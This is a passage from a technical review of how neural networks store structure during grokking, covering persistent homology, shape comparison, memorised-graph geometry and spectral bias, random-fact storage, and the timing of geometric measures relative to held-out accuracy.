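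Tang and colleagues applied persistent homology to modular addition with *p* = 113, 149 and 197. They trained a two-layer transformer and a simpler feed-forward network on 20%, 25% or 30% of the pairs, with five seeds for each setting, and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. At selected checkpoints, they centred and normalised the token embeddings, then recorded the persistence of the longest-lasting loop and the total for all loops.

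For the transformer with *p* = 197, the longest persistence stayed at about 0.08 while the network was memorising and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it generalised. Networks with more training data generalised earlier and formed loops earlier. In the feed-forward network, the longest persistence rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 in the embeddings, and to between 0.4 and 0.5 in the third hidden layer. The loops in the transformer lagged behind accuracy, and the section on training curves covers the exact order of events.

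The total persistence is harder to interpret. It started at about 20 in the transformer, where no single loop had a persistence above 0.08, so there must have been at least 250 loops, presumably nearly all of them noise. As the networks generalised, the total rose in the embeddings, but in the third hidden layer of the feed-forward network it fell for the two smaller primes and rose slightly for the largest.

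To check that the loops depended on generalisation, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still generalised, and the correlation between test accuracy and the longest loop in the embeddings was between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20% shuffled, the transformer didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08. Test accuracy barely changed in that case, so the low correlation isn't informative by itself. The better evidence is that the loops became weaker as more labels were shuffled.

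Tang and colleagues compared the loops with local dimension and a Fourier transform. Local dimension fell as the loops strengthened, but they measured it in the second layer's hidden vectors and the loops in the embeddings, so the curves describe different parts of the network. The Fourier comparison covers only one run, in which the embeddings gradually concentrated on a few frequencies as test accuracy rose. The study doesn't show that persistent homology detects anything on this task that a Fourier transform would miss, although persistent homology has the advantage of not requiring the order of the numbers.

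Loop detection requires a task with a loop in it. When Tang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, test accuracy rose, but no dominant loop formed. A loop could also be hidden if a network uses several circles at once. With five circles of similar size, the points wind around all of them together in ten dimensions, and there may be no single loop that stands out.

### Comparing whole shapes

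Another way to avoid specifying a relation is to check whether a set of items has the same overall shape in two contexts. Procrustes analysis moves, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, and the remaining squared distance is the disparity. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied it to language models' representations of the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. The average disparity between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

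The tasks used largely separate directions. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained further on mathematical text, the main directions for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variance in another. A parallelism score could therefore be close to 0 even though the activations for the numbers formed nearly the same shape in both tasks.

The shuffled baseline is essential here because a lookup code can match perfectly across contexts. With three letters in each context, the code forms an equilateral triangle in both, and the two triangles fit each other exactly. They fit just as well with the letters in the wrong order, so the baseline mismatch is also 0 and the lookup code shows no advantage over the shuffled version.

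A further difficulty with real networks is that the same number token occurs in every task, so even arbitrary vectors would keep some of their irregular shape from one sentence to the next, and shuffling would make the fit worse. An untrained network would be a useful control. Hu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the shape is meaningful. In most of the tasks, similarity decreased steadily as the difference between two numbers grew.

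| Measure | Required knowledge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism score | The relation | Relations that rotate, and the loss of other variables |
| Cross-condition generalisation | The relation and the contexts | Relations that a linear classifier can't carry over |
| Parallelogram count | The rule of the task | Circles, and structure hidden among unused directions |
| Fourier concentration | The group and the order of its elements | Circles in another order, and whether later layers use them |
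| Shape comparison | Which items correspond | Whether the shared shape reflects a relation or arbitrary keys |
| Longest loop | Nothing | Lines, grids, and items in the wrong places on a loop |

### Unexpected solutions

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network adds numbers and built their measures from that solution, so the measures can't detect a different solution. If a network learned another general method, its Fourier concentration might stay as low as that of a network that had memorised the training pairs. Accuracy on held-out combinations would distinguish the two networks, and a network that generalises without the predicted geometry is a good candidate for closer analysis.

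When there are few conditions, a researcher can test every possible grouping instead of naming one in advance, as Bernardi and colleagues did with their 35 groupings. The number rises to 6,435 for 16 conditions and about 300 million for 32, so larger designs require a random sample. Testing many groupings also produces false positives, about two in 35 tests at the usual 5% threshold. Zeng and Wang therefore correct for the number of groupings. The search covers only two-way divisions, so it wouldn't identify conditions arranged in a circle.

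One can also derive the expected geometry from the training data before looking at any network. The next section covers memorised graphs, for which the graph's eigenvectors predict the geometry.

Finally, a researcher can check how much of the network's behaviour the known structure explains. Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's outputs with a weighted sum of waves at the five frequencies. The sum accounted for 95% of the variance in the outputs, and the loss on test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. A sharp rise in the loss would have meant that structure outside those frequencies was contributing to the answers.

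## A worked case: memorised graphs

Noroozizadeh and colleagues carried out a nearly complete diagnosis on memorised graphs. They set a behavioural test that lookup should fail, measured the embeddings in four ways, and trained control networks that could only use lookup. A graph also determines the expected geometry, so they could compare the embeddings with a prediction instead of searching for unknown groupings.

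### The path-star task

Their main test uses the graph of separate paths described earlier, which they call a path-star. The largest versions had 10,000 paths. Training mixes edge-memorisation examples, where the network gets a node and must give an adjacent one, with path-finding examples, where it gets a leaf (the node at the far end of a path) and must give the route to it from the root. A few "pause" tokens between the leaf and the route give the network more computation before it has to answer. They then test the network on the leaves left out of the path-finding examples.

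Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task in 2024 so that networks trained to predict the next token would fail at it. In their version, each input lists the edges of a new, small graph, so the network has no fixed graph to memorise. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes how networks learn the later edges of the route early in training, while the first remains harder. During training the network sees the correct route so far, and after the first edge only one listed edge continues it. Once the network has learned to follow that edge, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn the first. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced the failure on graphs with 2 to 20 paths, where the networks did no better than choosing a path at random.

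The result was very different when the network had to memorise one fixed graph. A 12-layer transformer was trained on the graph's edges and the first node of each training path. It then predicted the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. With 10,000 paths, a random guess would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

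When the researchers trained networks on whole routes, they also checked the order in which the networks learned the nodes. A network that traced the path back from the leaf should learn the node next to the leaf first and the node next to the root last. The networks learned the nodes in no particular order, so they probably didn't build up the answer one step at a time.

Results were weaker on a harder graph, where every node between the root and the leaves had two children, so the network had to choose at each step. Accuracy was above chance, but the task was much harder when the test branches shared no nodes with the training routes.

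### Why composing lookups should be hard

Tracing a path backwards by lookup takes up to ten steps, and the network gets no feedback until the end. If it had ten candidate operations for each step, there would be 10¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences, and nine correct steps followed by a wrong one would score no better than ten wrong steps. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there would be almost none to follow. The difficulty therefore grows exponentially with the length of the path.

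*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also supports this expectation, noting that ordinary transformers have difficulty learning to chain facts stored in their weights. But this does not prove it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that most theoretical results show only that the hardest function in some class is hard to learn, which may not apply to this task.

They also tested the expectation by freezing the transformer's token embeddings at their random starting values. The network failed to learn the path-star task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence, since another architecture might succeed.

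The problem is much easier if all the nodes on a path have similar vectors. The network then only has to choose the root's neighbour that is most similar to the leaf, which takes one comparison instead of ten lookups. The embeddings were arranged this way. On unseen paths, the leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths.

### Edges alone are enough

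Training on routes might have created these clusters, because it rewards the network for connecting leaves with first nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore trained networks on the edges alone. Leaves and first nodes still clustered by path, although no training example contained both. The clustering was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer.

They then trained these networks further to predict the first node from the leaf. Accuracy on unseen paths peaked high but usually fell soon afterwards, which they attribute to the damage further training can do to stored facts. Peak accuracy is a favourable measure, but with thousands of paths to choose from, a high peak is very unlikely to be luck, so the edge-only network must already have contained most of the structure it needed.

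### Four tests on a cycle

The detailed measurements come from small graphs because the large ones are hard to inspect. The clearest example is a cycle of 15 nodes, each joined to the next. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a simple network on this cycle, with an embedding layer, one middle matrix and an output layer that reuses the embeddings. If the embeddings are arbitrary, the middle matrix must store the edges as a lookup.

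An organised arrangement may still capture only which nodes are neighbours. Suppose each edge has its own coordinate, and each node has a 1 in the coordinates of its two edges and 0 elsewhere. Neighbours then share one non-zero coordinate, while all other pairs of nodes are at right angles. The table compares this code with three others by the cosine similarity of nodes one, two and seven steps apart.

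| Arrangement | One step | Two steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, orthogonal vectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local, one coordinate per edge | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, turning 24° per step | 0.91 | 0.67 | −0.98 |
| Zigzag, turning 168° per step | −0.98 | 0.91 | −0.10 |

The simplest test is to plot the embeddings in three dimensions. For most networks the plots use UMAP, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. Plots reveal zigzags and arbitrary arrangements well, but they can give false positives. UMAP could draw the local code as a ring by linking each node to its neighbours, even though nodes two or more steps apart have no similarity.

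A cosine heatmap avoids this problem by showing the similarity of every pair of nodes directly. The researcher compares it with the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. In a global arrangement, similarity fades gradually with distance, as it did in the small transformer trained on the cycle. If only adjacent nodes are similar, the arrangement looks local, but this can be a false negative. The local code in the table, for example, contains a perfect circle that is visible if we keep only two of its directions, but the other directions hide it in the full heatmap.

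The third test looks for these directions using the eigenvectors of the graph. An eigenvector assigns a number to each node such that, if we replace every number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, all of them are multiplied by the same factor, the eigenvalue. On a 15-node cycle the eigenvectors are waves with *k* = 0, 1, … 7 full periods around the ring, and their eigenvalues are

λₖ = 2 cos(24° × *k*).

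The wave with *k* = 0 gives every node the same number, so it carries no information about the graph. The two waves with *k* = 1, a sine and a cosine, have the next largest eigenvalue, 1.83, and together place the nodes on a circle. The test measures how strongly the embeddings vary along each eigenvector, relative to the first informative one. Embeddings in a lookup vary about equally along all the eigenvectors, while those in a global arrangement are concentrated along the top ones even more than the eigenvalues would suggest. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't identify a specific way this test can go wrong, but they rank eigenvectors by signed eigenvalue, so a zigzag ranks last and can make an organised code look less global.

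The last test, the geometric margin, gives a single number:

1. Find the main directions of the embeddings.
2. Remove every part of the middle matrix that connects one of these directions to another, leaving a single multiplier for each direction.
3. For each node, subtract the highest score of any non-neighbour from the lowest score of any neighbour.
4. Take the smallest result over all the nodes.

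A positive margin shows that the embeddings can reproduce every edge through similarity, without an intermediate lookup table. It doesn't prove that the arrangement is global, because suitable multipliers would give the local code a positive margin too. A negative margin may be a false negative, because different multipliers might have made it positive. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore judge the four tests together.

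### Zigzags and negative eigenvalues

In some networks, neighbours end up far apart while nodes two steps apart end up close together. This pattern comes from other eigenvectors of the graph, although it looks like a failure to learn it. The waves with *k* = 7, whose eigenvalue is −1.96, turn by 168° at each step, so one step leads almost to the opposite side and two steps lead nearly back to the start.

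The zigzag is one way to stop the network from answering with the node it was given. On the circle, each node has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.91 with its neighbours. If we subtract the zigzag's similarities from the circle's, the node scores 1 − 1 = 0 with itself and 0.91 − (−0.98) = 1.89 with its neighbours. The highest-scoring non-neighbour is now three steps away and scores 1.12, so the neighbours' margin over the best wrong answer rises from −0.09 to 0.77.

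The subtraction requires a negative multiplier. Either a middle matrix or an output layer with its own weights can supply one. A network that computes only dot products between embeddings can't do the subtraction, and its embeddings don't zigzag.

This explanation can also be tested by adding an edge from each node to itself. Each node then becomes a correct answer for itself, so the network no longer needs to suppress it. The added edges increase every eigenvalue by 1, which raises the circle's to 2.83 and leaves the zigzag's at only −0.96. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added these edges, the heatmap became much smoother, as predicted. A zigzag is therefore still geometric memory, though a clustering measure based on neighbours being close would not detect it.

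### What tips the balance towards lookup

The large transformers had room to store the graph as a lookup, so a lack of capacity does not explain why they organised their embeddings. According to a theoretical result that Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite, a layer of width 384 can store roughly 384², or 147,000, associations between fixed vectors. A graph with 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 edges, counting both directions. The evidence is more direct for the small networks, which memorised every edge when their embeddings were frozen.

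Regularisation isn't necessary either, though it can help. The table shows how the settings affected the simple network on the cycle. Each run used 512 embedding dimensions and 10,000 training steps. The initial spread is the standard deviation of the random starting embeddings, and dropout randomly switches off units during training.

| Initial spread | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
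| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometric, margin 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Geometric, but weaker |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup, margin −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

The two margins come from runs that differ in both initial spread and learning rate. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because only the initial spread changes, and that change was enough to produce a lookup instead of an organised arrangement. A likely reason is that a larger spread makes the starting vectors longer, so the same update changes their direction far less. With 512 dimensions, their length is about 23 for a spread of 1 and 0.45 for a spread of 0.02.

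The effect of dropout is less clear, because the run with dropout also had a learning rate ten times higher, and a higher learning rate strengthens the geometry by itself. The lookup in the third row may be temporary, since a network with such a low learning rate might have organised its embeddings if trained for more than 10,000 steps.

### Which forms first

In the wide networks mentioned earlier, lookup took two steps, against about 100 to 200 for organised embeddings, so gradient descent does not seem to favour organised embeddings because it finds them first. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conclude that networks typically store the edges as a lookup before organising them, and suggest that graph memorisation is a minimal example of grokking.

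The two results are hard to compare directly. The networks that formed a lookup in two steps had frozen embeddings, so they could only form a lookup, and their learning rate of 0.1 was too high for the geometry to form at all. The organised embeddings appeared after about 200 steps in networks with trainable embeddings, at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. With only 32 dimensions, a lookup of the small path-star took about 500 steps. The experiments show that lookup can be much easier to find, but they don't follow a single network from one form of storage to the other.

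The geometry may also arise because it describes the data in fewer bits than a lookup does. On the 15-node cycle, a lookup must store one node name per edge, which takes 15 × log₂ 15 = 59 bits, or 117 if it stores both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that a circle needs two coordinates per node with about 7.5 possible values each, which takes 15 × 2 × log₂ 7.5 = 87 bits. The circle is shorter only when the lookup stores both directions. Small transformers trained on one direction still developed organised embeddings, so a shorter description can't be the whole explanation.

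### Structure without a rule

The edges follow no rule that the network could learn. If training left out one edge of the cycle, the remaining edges would form a line, and its ends would lie far apart in the embeddings. The geometry would therefore suggest that the missing edge doesn't exist. A ring or a set of clusters shows how the network stores its facts, but isn't evidence that the network could have inferred any of them.

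This differs from modular addition, where a circle lets the network answer pairs it never saw. On the path-star graph, the new answers concern routes, which follow from the edges. A researcher who finds organised embeddings therefore still has to identify the held-out questions whose answers follow from the training data, and test the network on them.

### Spectral bias

To explain where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a version of Node2Vec, which turns the nodes of a graph into vectors. This version scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their embeddings, with no matrix between them, so it can't store an ordinary lookup. When they trained it on the edges of the cycle, the embeddings used only the two directions that form the circle, even though they had 100 dimensions available and no regularisation. They call this preference for the top eigenvectors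 a spectral bias.

Let **V** be the table of embeddings, with one row per node. At each training step, it changes by

Δ**V** = η**CV**, with **C** = (**T** − **P**) + (**T** − **P**)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate. **T** contains the target probabilities, which on the cycle are 1/2 for each neighbour and 0 for every other node, and **P** contains the probabilities the network currently assigns. Each wave on the cycle is an eigenvector of **T**, with eigenvalue cos(24° × *k*).

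The analysis assumes that the starting embeddings are nearly orthogonal and long enough for each node to predict itself. **P** is then close to the identity matrix, so **C** multiplies a wave with *k* periods by 2(cos(24° × *k*) − 1). This factor is −0.17 for the circle, −0.66 for the waves with *k* = 2 and −3.96 for the zigzag. All three shrink, but at very different rates. If **C** stayed constant, 100 steps with η = 0.01 would leave 84% of the circle, 52% of the *k* = 2 waves and 2% of the zigzag.

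But **C** changes over time. As the faster waves disappear, neighbouring nodes become more similar and the network gives these neighbours more probability. The eigenvalue of **P** for the circle falls from 1 until it matches the target of 0.91. **C** then multiplies the circle by 0, so the circle stops shrinking while the remaining waves continue to fade.

The circle captures global structure because the waves that form it change slowly around the ring, so each node's position reflects nodes many steps away. In effect, the network has learned single edges and discarded the fine detail that would keep distant nodes unrelated.

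This account is incomplete even for Node2Vec. It relies on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but didn't prove. More importantly, it can't explain why a deeper network learns geometry instead of lookup, because ordinary lookup isn't possible in Node2Vec. Transformers had less tidy embeddings than Node2Vec, and the researchers conjecture that transformers combine the same spectral bias with some lookup. They leave open how to measure the mixture, or even how to separate the two in a network with many layers. They also don't know how far the results extend to other graphs, larger models or natural language.

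Huang and colleagues' earlier explanation, which concerns two-step reasoning, is that when training covers only some of the two-step connections, gradient descent tends to fill in the rest in the simplest way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reply that edge-only training has no missing connections to fill in, yet the geometry still appears. They accept that a subtler version of the explanation might apply.

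### Random facts as sums

The networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts use a different kind of geometric storage, in which similarity between items need not reflect distance in a graph. In the idealised version, the attribute components of a subject's vector occupy separate blocks, one per relation, and the MLP selects the block for the queried relation.

No two subjects share an attribute for the same relation, so their corresponding blocks never match and their vectors are almost at right angles. A cosine heatmap of the subjects would look like one produced by lookup, even though the vectors contain every fact. The linear readouts described earlier and two interventions detect this kind of storage.

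One intervention changes a network's activations as little as possible so that they encode a different attribute for one relation. In networks with enough capacity, the answer for that relation usually changed to match, and the answers for the other relations stayed the same.

In the other experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues drew a new set of random facts, wrote them into the subject embeddings using the linear readouts, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The edited network answered many questions about the new facts without retraining. A network that stored the old facts in its MLP should have performed at chance, as the control networks with frozen embeddings nearly did. This is stronger evidence about where the facts are stored than any of the four graph tests, which only measure a trained network.

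The two kinds of storage also need different embedding dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues searched for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. This dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned. When they were frozen, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP had a fixed width, and to the square root of that number if the MLP widened with the embeddings. However, the total number of parameters in their construction is similar to that of a lookup, because the facts move into the embedding table. The smaller dimension therefore does not fully explain why training finds this solution.

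Long chains of random facts remained hard despite organised storage. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on chains of up to four relations among 2,048 subjects. With learned embeddings, accuracy was nearly perfect when the network wrote out the intermediate steps, but without them it fell sharply as the number of steps and relations increased. One layer may be too few for such chains. The structure of the facts probably matters too, because ten steps back from a leaf on a path-star lead to a node in the same cluster, whereas a chain of random facts can end anywhere.

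Language models show signs of similar storage. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from the activations for a subject, such as a person or a film, to the output vector for one of its attributes. They did this for five models and tested the maps on subjects left out of the fitting. For people, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the network, so measuring only the embeddings would have missed much of the structure. These results are correlational, and Ravfogel and colleagues have confirmed the selection mechanism only in their small networks.

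## Reading the curves over training: order, lag and convergence

The graph experiments suggest that networks form a lookup before they organise their representations, but the two timings come from different networks. To find the order within a single run, a researcher has to record separately when held-out accuracy rises, when a geometric measure first changes, and when that measure settles.

### One curve, three dates

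In an invented run, the token embeddings start with an effective rank of 50. The rank begins to fall at step 8,000 and is 40 at step 10,000, when held-out accuracy passes 90%. By step 28,000 the rank is 13, nine-tenths of the way from 40 to the value of 10 where it levels off.

The geometry leads accuracy by 2,000 steps if we date it by its first change, but lags by 18,000 steps if we date it by when it settles. A single measurement at the accuracy jump would give a rank of 40, four times the final value.

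Yunis and colleagues disagree with Truong about when low rank appears. The disagreement may be partly of this kind, because a fall in rank that begins near the jump and ends long after it would fit both reports.

Dating a measure's first change requires a rule that ignores noise. One option is to take the first checkpoint at which the measure leaves the range found in untrained networks and stays outside it for several checkpoints. If the measure has already moved during memorisation, its range on the memorisation plateau is a better reference. It helps to record both when accuracy first clearly exceeds chance and when it passes 90% or 95%, because a measure can change before accuracy reaches the higher threshold but not before it exceeds chance, as may have happened with Golwala's clustering alarm.

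### An audit for settled values

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Truong gives a procedure for checking whether a measure has settled. It needs the measure and the held-out accuracy at regular checkpoints, from several seeds in each training setting:

1. Find the onset step, the first at which median held-out accuracy reaches 90%.
2. Average the measure over the final tenth of training to get its floor.
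3. Find the settling step, the first after onset at which the measure has completed 90% of the drop from its onset value to the floor.
4. If training ends before the measure settles, mark the run as cut off instead of giving it a date.
5. Set aside any setting in which the networks never fully generalise or the measure falls by less than a quarter of its onset value.
6. Check that the floor is a real plateau, since a long run may still end during a fall.

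The last three steps prevent false dates. A run that stops while the rank is still falling has too high a floor, so the rank seems to settle too early. A setting that never compresses has almost no drop to measure, so noise determines its settling step. The search in step 3 starts at onset, so the lag can never be negative and only its size is informative.

Truong applied the audit to small feed-forward networks trained for 200,000 steps on addition and multiplication modulo 59. In each setting, Truong held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple of the value that an ordinary run reaches at grokking, which changes how quickly the networks generalise. The effective rank of the embeddings at the jump was typically 3 to 5 times its settled value, with a median of 3.3. For addition, it fell from about 50 to 7 in the fastest settings and from about 10 to 4 in the slowest.

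The rank at the jump can be a poor guide to the final rank. In two neighbouring settings it was about 46 and 48, but the first ended near 42 and the second near 12. The first setting also levelled off at about 99% held-out accuracy without reaching 100%, and step 5 excludes it.

The rank settled a median of 18,000 steps after the jump for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. These figures depend on the tolerance in step 3. The lag is about 11,000 steps if the rank has to complete only 80% of its drop, and about 25,000 if it has to complete 95%.

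The pattern also appeared with ordinary weight decay, which matters because few researchers fix the weight norm in this way. In those runs, the median rank fell from 37 at the jump to 18 on addition, and from 23 to 3 on parity, the task of judging whether a string contains an even number of ones. The participation ratio on addition was also too high at the jump, by a factor of 2.2.

The effect was smaller in one-layer transformers, where the rank at the jump was 1.3 to 1.5 times its settled value and took about 27,000 steps to settle. These results come from three seeds per setting. With fixed norms, only 16 of 21 runs reached 90% accuracy.

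Comparisons between settings need a reasonable number of settings and values that have settled. Across five settings for addition, the correlation between the weight norm and the settling step was 0.95, which suggested that a single process governed both generalisation and compression. The correlation fell to 0.29 when Truong extended the range to nine settings.

### The effect of layer normalisation

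A useful summary of the timing is the share of the compression that a network has completed by the jump:

(initial rank − rank at the jump) / (initial rank − settled rank).

In the invented run, this is (50 − 40)/(50 − 10) = 0.25. Truong compared three kinds of network under ordinary weight decay, including two transformers that differed only in whether they used LayerNorm.

| Network | Compression completed by the jump | Rank at the jump ÷ settled rank |
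|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | 3.2 |

Much of the difference between the two transformers at the jump is in how far each has compressed by then, so comparing them only at that point doesn't show that LayerNorm leads to a more complex solution. These results come from few seeds and only 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

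It is unclear why LayerNorm delays compression. It may do so by making the network insensitive to the overall size of its input vectors, so that the network can answer correctly while its embeddings still have a high rank. Truong first fixed what result would count against this idea, then tested it by rescaling each embedding to a standard size without the rest of LayerNorm. These networks had completed 0.90 of their compression by the jump, much like those with no normalisation, so the explanation failed.

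### Measures that lead

Some measures change before accuracy does. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measures how far the units of a hidden layer agree on a single frequency. For each unit, the method averages the activation over all inputs with the same answer, orders these averages by answer, and finds the strongest frequency in the resulting sequence. The score is the share of units that have the most common strongest frequency, rescaled so that full agreement gives 1 and an even spread gives 0.

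As with Fourier concentration, the result depends on the order of the list. Sivasankar trained 20 two-layer transformers on modular multiplication for each of three primes and computed the score from the same activations in several orders, including multiplicative order and ordinary counting order. For *p* = 7, the multiplicative order is the earlier sequence 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The score counted as having risen once it reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps.

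In multiplicative order, the score rose on average 1,960 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95% for *p* = 59, 1,237 steps before for *p* = 97 and 405 steps before for *p* = 113. In counting order, it rose on average 1,300 to 2,300 steps after that point, and in some networks it never rose. The activations were identical, so the difference in timing came only from the choice of order.

The threshold of 0.5 favours the multiplicative order, because untrained networks already score higher in it than in counting order. For *p* = 97, the 95th percentile among untrained networks was 0.24 in multiplicative order and 0.05 in counting order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above each order's untrained level, the multiplicative order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for every prime.

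A change in a measure before test accuracy rises is weak evidence that the measure has detected the general solution. Across these runs and others on six more tasks, 179 networks grokked, and all of them fitted their training sets first. On average, fitting the training set preceded grokking by longer than the change in the frequency score did. Anything that changes while a network memorises will therefore come before grokking, even if it is unrelated to the general solution.

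The score was also a poor predictor of when a particular network would generalise. The rank correlation between the two dates, computed within each task, averaged only 0.18. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between them varied more from seed to seed than the date of grokking did.

Truong cites a lead of about 1,700 steps for this kind of measure on modular addition. That figure comes from an earlier version of Sivasankar's paper, and the current version withdraws the earlier one's causal and predictive claims. The measured layer may also matter less than other components. In a single addition run, removing it lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

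### Measures that lag

To estimate the lag between accuracy and the topological measures, Tang and colleagues computed how much each curve changed from one checkpoint to the next, then shifted one series of changes against the other until the two matched best. This method doesn't require dating individual events. They estimated that accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology in transformers, and that the lag was close to zero in feed-forward networks.

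The transformer lag spans only two checkpoints. Tang and colleagues describe it as a lag of the topology in general, but their transformer curves track how far apart the representations are before links join them into one piece. This distance can shrink without a loop forming, so the evidence that loops form after the accuracy jump is weaker than the summary suggests.

| Measure | Event | Timing relative to accuracy |
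|---|---|---|
| Frequency agreement, multiplicative order (Sivasankar) | First lasting rise | 405 to 1,960 steps before |
| Frequency agreement, counting order (Sivasankar) | First lasting rise | About 1,300 to 2,300 steps after |
| Connectedness, transformer (Tang and colleagues) | Best match between changes | About 1,000 steps after |
| Topological measures, feed-forward network (Tang and colleagues) | Best match between changes | Close to zero |
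| Embedding rank, feed-forward network (Truong) | Settling | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |
| Embedding rank, transformer (Truong) | Settling | About 27,000 steps after |

The rows come from different tasks and networks and date different events, so they don't establish a single sequence in which units agree on a frequency, accuracy rises, the points draw together and the rank finally falls. Matching the changes in two curves mostly aligns their steepest parts, whereas a settling date marks the end of a slow decline. The same curve could therefore give a lag of 1,000 steps by one method and 18,000 by the other. Truong makes a similar point and suggests computing all the measures on the same run.

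The choice of measure also matters in image classification. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (2024) finds that the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one example affects the outputs for others, moves away from its initial state well before test accuracy rises. The representational geometry changes closer to when accuracy rises.

### Plateaus that do not last

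A measure can settle and later start to move again. In some of Truong's feed-forward networks with low weight decay, the embedding rank was about 22 at the jump and stayed near that value for a while. The weight norm then roughly doubled, and the rank fell to about 4. A run that ended on the first plateau would have passed the check in step 6.

Test accuracy can also fall after a network has generalised. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around one million, then fell to about 50% while training accuracy remained perfect. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, although they describe it as a collapse to chance. A transformer trained on modular addition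 also lost its test accuracy long after grokking.

This differs from ungrokking, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) described earlier in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised loses its test accuracy when training continues on a smaller dataset, whereas Prakash and Martin kept the dataset the same. Adding weight decay to the digit network made the late drop much smaller.

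At a single checkpoint, the collapsed network and one that has not yet grokked both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Several common measures did not distinguish the two. Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, was similar at peak accuracy and deep in the collapse. The weight norm and two measures of complexity did not clearly show the change either.

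Prakash and Martin had more success with a test on the weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should leave a predictable spread of eigenvalues, and counted the eigenvalues far outside it. In the digit network, the two layers they examined had no outliers at 100,000 or one million steps. By ten million steps, the first layer had an average of 7.5 and the second had one. With weight decay, the counts were two and one even though accuracy had dropped only slightly, so the presence of outliers does not show how much accuracy the network has lost.

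A second measure, the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, fell during the collapse in the digit network and rose in modular addition. Like dimensionality, it therefore does not always change in the same direction.

### Does lookup come first?

The image classifiers of Stephenson and colleagues grouped mislabelled pictures by their true classes before memorising the wrong labels. Grokking suggests the opposite order, with memorisation first and organisation later. Wang and colleagues tested whether memorisation comes first using artificial grammars, where they could follow both processes over a long training run.

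In the language described earlier, any M token can precede any N token, and any P token can precede any Q token. To test whether the categories occupied whole regions of embedding space, Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the M tokens and of the P tokens to get a centre for each category. They fed the network 200 artificial vectors evenly spaced along the line between the centres and recorded which category it predicted next. In an organised space, the network should predict N tokens from vectors near the M centre and Q tokens from vectors near the P centre, with a smooth change in between.

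| Network | Structure visible by | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 8 dimensions | Step 550 | Stable until training ended at step 5,000 |
| 4 layers, 32 dimensions | Step 400 | Weaker by step 500,000, but still present |
| 4 layers, 128 dimensions | Step 300 | Weaker by step 76,000, and later gone |

The largest network organised its embeddings earliest and lost the structure most completely. By the end of training, even the M centre gave N tokens a very low probability. In the other two seeds, the structure also became weaker and more fragmented.

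The network could still predict the right category after real M and P tokens in held-out combinations, though less reliably than before. Wang and colleagues conclude that the space between the tokens had become meaningless and that only the tokens' positions still mattered. The embeddings may instead have spread out in many directions. The average of 50 nearly orthogonal vectors is only about a seventh as long as each vector, so the M centre would then be unlike any real M token. The network might predict poorly from that point even if the M tokens still shared a component that later layers could use. Training a linear classifier on some of the M and P tokens and testing it on the rest would help to distinguish these explanations.

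The second language gives clearer evidence about the order because its baseline in bits is exact. Wang and colleagues trained networks of three sizes for a million steps. In all three, the losses on training and held-out strings fell together towards the value for perfect knowledge of the grammar, so the networks did not begin with a lookup.

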